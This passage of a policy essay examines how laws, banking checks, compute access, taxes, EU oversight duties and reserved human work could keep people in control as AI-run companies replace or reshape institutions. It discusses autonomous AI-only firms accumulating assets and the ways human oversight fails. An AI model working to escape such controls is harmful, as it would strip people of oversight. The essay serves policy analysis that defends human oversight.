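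The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them personhood. It will lapse when the legislative session ends this month unless both chambers pass it first. The Kentucky proposal would also stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability, as James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

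These measures would probably not stop Bayern's method, because the legal person in it is the LLC. Missouri's *HB 1746*, for example, excludes AI systems from the definition of a person but keeps any entity that state law already recognises, including LLCs. A ban on AI directors or managers would address the method more directly, but a founder could avoid it by giving the software no post and having the operating agreement require the LLC to follow the software's decisions. The bills' sponsors mostly had other aims. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* traces the bills to religious belief, child safety and the wish to keep people accountable for harm.

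### Money, liability and computing power

American banks have to identify at least one person with significant responsibility for running a company before they open its account, so an automated lender would have to find such a person or lie. Bayern (2014) pointed out in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* that Bitcoin lets software do business without a bank. But most borrowers want money that their landlords and suppliers will accept, and the businesses that exchange Bitcoin for dollars also have to check their customers' identities. Payment checks should therefore work as long as AI-only firms trade mainly with people. They would become much less effective once those firms could buy what they needed from one another in a currency nobody could freeze.

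Liability discourages harm without stopping a company from opening. An LLC's members normally risk only what they have put in. If a company with no members harms its borrowers, they can claim only what the company owns, which may be very little. Lawmakers could make the founder or the software's supplier pay the rest, or require the company to buy insurance. An insurer would have its own money at stake, so it might inspect the software or insist on a person in charge. But insurance suits cases where someone suffers a loss that can be measured in money, such as when a lender wrongly seizes a house. Nobody can file a claim for losing influence over the banking system, and an insurer might be willing to cover a careful, profitable lender even if no one controlled it.

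The quickest way to stop a company that is already operating is to cut off its computing power. Most firms rent it from a few large cloud providers, which could cut off a customer long before a court dissolved the company. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making these providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. A government could go further and make them ask who can shut down a customer's systems. That requirement would not cover a company that owned its computers or rented them in a country without the rule. Cutting off a lender also becomes harder to justify as it grows, because the loss of one that held half of a country's loans could cause a financial crisis.

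### Taxing AI owners or exposing them to competition

Competition law is not well suited to preventing replacement, because a competition authority would normally welcome a new lender that cut prices. The law might do more about the companies that supply the AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) compares competition among these suppliers with taxes on them.

The simulation follows 2,000 households in a country, such as Britain, that buys its AI from a foreign owner. The owner charges more than the AI costs to run, and this surplus, or rent, is about an eighth of the country's output. In the main version, the owner uses the rent to buy the country's assets. If nobody intervenes, the owner ends up with about 69% of the capital stock.

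| Policy | Foreign share of the capital stock | Tax revenue from capital and AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 69% | Very low |
| Full set of taxes | About 34% | About 7.6% of output |
| The same taxes, if the owner books profits elsewhere | About 48% | About 5.3% of output |
| Complete competition between AI suppliers | Close to zero | Very low |

Competition removes the rent, leaving the owner nothing to invest and the government nothing to tax, whereas taxation takes a share of the rent. Wossnig therefore describes the two policies as substitutes in reducing foreign ownership but opposites in their effect on public finances. If the owner responds to taxation by supplying less capable AI, output falls to about four-fifths of its untaxed level. Competition barely changes labour's share of income.

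The size of the rent is an assumption, and the ownership result depends on what the owner does with the rent. If the owner takes all the rent home as goods, foreign ownership falls to zero without any policy, though the country invests less and becomes poorer.

The simulation tracks who owns capital, but people could own every company in Britain without being able to direct any of them. It also has only one representative firm. Wossnig acknowledges that it "does not model competition between distinct AI-native and human-incumbent firms" and calls adding this the natural next extension. As a rough substitute, Wossnig lets AI's share of total output grow as automation increases, and foreign ownership then reaches 95% or more.

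The comparison between the two policies could change if separate firms were taken into account. Competition between suppliers makes AI cheaper, which would help an AI-only lender undercut a bank with loan officers. Taxes on AI would probably make it more expensive and slow the lender down. A government that chose competition to keep ownership at home might therefore speed up replacement. The simulation cannot capture this effect.

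### Buying software and keeping the right to decide

An organisation that is modifying itself often gets its first clear chance to set limits when it buys an AI system. A ministry choosing between suppliers can insist on keeping its own records, testing the software with cases of its choice, and being able to move to another supplier later. Once its staff and data depend on one system, it has much less bargaining power. Setting these conditions raises the price and may put off small suppliers. The conditions also don't cover AI features that suppliers later add to software already in use.

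A government can also require that a person take part in certain decisions. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, and the SCHUFA case was decided under that rule. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that scores individuals' credit, but not software that settles home insurance claims.

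The European Commission's *Article 14*, as it has stood since 27 July 2026, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse a result, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. The Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

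None of this applies yet. The main high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but on 29 June EU governments gave final approval to a delay, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The amending law came into force on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

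- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices

The duty gives people the power to overrule a system but doesn't require them to use that power well. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough. For example, a bank could train its loan officers and give them a stop button, and they might still approve every decision the system makes.

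### Whether human reviewers catch errors

Reviewers often accept errors that they would not have made working alone. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Long training helped, but the most experienced radiologists still fell from 82% to about 45%.

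More accurate software may weaken human oversight. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes an "accuracy-trust paradox", in which people trust an accurate system more and so notice fewer of its failures. Reviewers can also overrule software when it is right. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better.

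A rule that a person must make each decision could increase mistakes when software is more accurate, and the person's approval could still become a formality. The rule may be worth having anyway, for reasons other than accuracy. For example, loan officers who see ordinary cases can notice that their bank has stopped lending to farmers, even if every refusal followed the policy.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they mostly expected people to do things that research suggests people cannot do. Green proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm. The planted errors described earlier could provide this evidence. A regulator could require reviewers to catch, say, 70% of them, and suspend automatic approvals at any bank whose reviewers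 caught fewer.

### Keeping skills, ending delegations and taxing automation

Reviewers can catch errors only while they know how to do the work. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, after finding that errors in manual flying had increased. An insurer could similarly reserve some claims for people to settle without software.

Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims a year, and a handler needs to settle 500 a year to stay in practice. Keeping 20 handlers in practice would take 10,000 claims, a tenth of the total. If a person costs $60 more per claim than the software, the insurer would pay an extra $600,000 a year. If the insurer chose these claims at random, they could also serve as the independent check described earlier. But a rival without this expense could charge less, so few insurers would keep handlers in practice this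 way unless a regulator required all of them to.

Expiry dates would make each delegation end unless someone renewed it, so the software's supporters would have to argue for keeping it, rather than a doubtful director having to persuade colleagues to remove it. Legislators have used expiry dates for other powers they were unsure about. The US Congress repeatedly renewed several surveillance powers it had granted after the attacks of 2001, but let three of them lapse in March 2020. Renewal can become routine, however, and directors can't realistically let a delegation expire if, as at the home insurer, no one could take over the work.

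Taxes can slow delegation without banning it. But a tax office would struggle to apply Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's tax on automated tasks to a new company, because there would be no record of people doing tasks there that AI had done from the start. Wossnig describes several American proposals from 2026 that would tax AI itself, including a charge on each token, the small piece of text suppliers use to measure usage. Wossnig prefers a tax on revenue, partly because the number of tokens does not track economic rent. Critics also warned that prices per token were falling about two-hundredfold a year, so a fixed charge would soon be either prohibitive or negligible. A revenue tax would reach both old and new firms that buy their AI from outside suppliers.

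### How the two sets of measures can conflict

A rule that binds only existing institutions can push work towards new ones. Suppose a country's banks make all its loans, and their officers decide 40% of them. A new law requires an officer to decide every bank loan, but it does not cover an automated lender that is not legally a bank. That lender charges less and takes 70% of the market. Although the banks obey the law, people now decide only 30% of the country's loans, down from 40%.

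American mortgage lending changed in a similar way after the 2008 financial crisis. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) found that lenders outside the banking system nearly doubled their market share between 2007 and 2015, and attributed roughly 60% of that growth to heavier regulation of banks and about 30% to technology. People ran these lenders, so the case is evidence about how business moves, not about how humans lose control.

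Keeping new lenders out avoids this problem but removes competition. A protected bank can still replace its loan officers with software to save money, and if it stops serving people well, borrowers have nowhere else to go. The barrier would also keep out a new lender that wanted to attract customers by employing experienced officers. People could therefore lose control of every bank even if the government kept them all in business.

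The conflict shrinks if a rule applies to an activity rather than a type of institution. The EU's oversight duty for credit scoring, for example, binds anyone who supplies or uses such a system in the EU. Under such a rule, an automated lender could open, but it would need competent people with authority over its software, just as an established bank would. New York similarly allowed ride-hailing companies to operate but licensed their drivers and cars.

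Common rules still favour large companies somewhat. If yearly tests of human skill cost each lender $1 million, they would add $1 to the cost of each loan at a bank making a million loans a year and $100 at one making 10,000. Regulators could exempt small lenders, but an AI-only company might then split itself into many small ones. A country that enforced the rules without other countries would also have to apply them to foreign companies lending to its residents, or it could lose business to those companies.

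### Whether to intervene early

Early intervention can deprive people of benefits. An automated lender may offer loans to people whom every bank has refused, and they would lose that credit if regulators kept the lender out of the market. Established companies would gain from the delay and might use the profits to lobby for its extension. Lawmakers could also choose the wrong target, because they would be acting before they knew how AI-run businesses behaved. The EU's postponement of its own rules suggests that regulating in advance is hard. Lewis Silkin reports that the amendments were partly a response to acknowledged problems in putting the Act into practice.

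The laws on AI personhood have attracted the same objection. The Regulatory Review calls them premature and too categorical, and criticizes them for closing the question permanently. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* notes that some scholars want to give AI systems limited personhood, like a company's, to encourage safe behaviour. It also accepts that personhood could help AI systems accumulate resources and power, and takes no firm position on which effect would be larger.

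The main reply is that some losses of control may be very expensive to reverse. Suppose acting now costs 50 and would certainly prevent a loss of control, while regaining control later would cost 200. Acting now is then worthwhile if the chance of losing control is above 50/200, or 25%. If regaining control would cost 1,000, because the skilled staff have gone and the new owners resist, the threshold falls to 5%. If early action worked only half the time, these thresholds would double to 50% and 10%.

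Wossnig's simulation gives limited support to this reply. Introducing the same redistributive tax later led to greater final wealth inequality, and the added inequality grew more than proportionally with the delay. But wealth may be easier or harder to redistribute than control is to regain.

The argument is strongest where skills take years to rebuild or where a new company would soon become too important to shut down. It is weak where a firm could rehire its old staff, as some did after disappointing experiments with AI. It also supports measures that preserve a choice while giving up little, such as keeping some claims for human handlers, over bans that give up most of the benefits. Early rules can also be hard to reverse once established companies profit from them, so they may need expiry dates as much as delegations to AI do.

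The deadlines in the table are judgements about when each measure would lose most of its effect.

| Measure | Route | Latest useful moment | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require every company to have a person able to change its goals | Replacement | Before AI-run companies hold large assets or spread across states | Paperwork for ordinary companies, and fewer experiments |
| Identity checks on bank accounts and payments | Replacement | While AI-only firms still trade mainly with people | Less privacy, and slower access to accounts |
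| Liability and compulsory insurance | Mainly replacement | Before a company can cause more harm than it or its insurer could pay for | Higher prices, and fewer small entrants |
| Conditions on access to computing power | Mainly replacement | Before essential services depend on the company, or it owns enough computers | Surveillance of customers, and business lost to other countries |
| Competition between AI suppliers | Replacement | Before one supplier dominates | No rent left to tax, and cheaper AI may speed up replacement |
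| Conditions on buying AI | Modification | Before signing the contract | Higher prices, and slower purchases |
| Rules that a person must decide | Modification, or both if they bind new firms | While reviewers can still recognise errors | Delays, and sometimes worse decisions |
| Reserving some work for people | Modification | Before experienced staff leave and training stops | Higher cost for each reserved case |
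| Expiry dates on delegation | Modification | While people could take the work back | Repeated reviews, and uncertainty for suppliers |
| Taxes on automation or AI revenue | Both | Before AI owners can move their profits or block the tax | Lower output, and slower adoption of useful AI |
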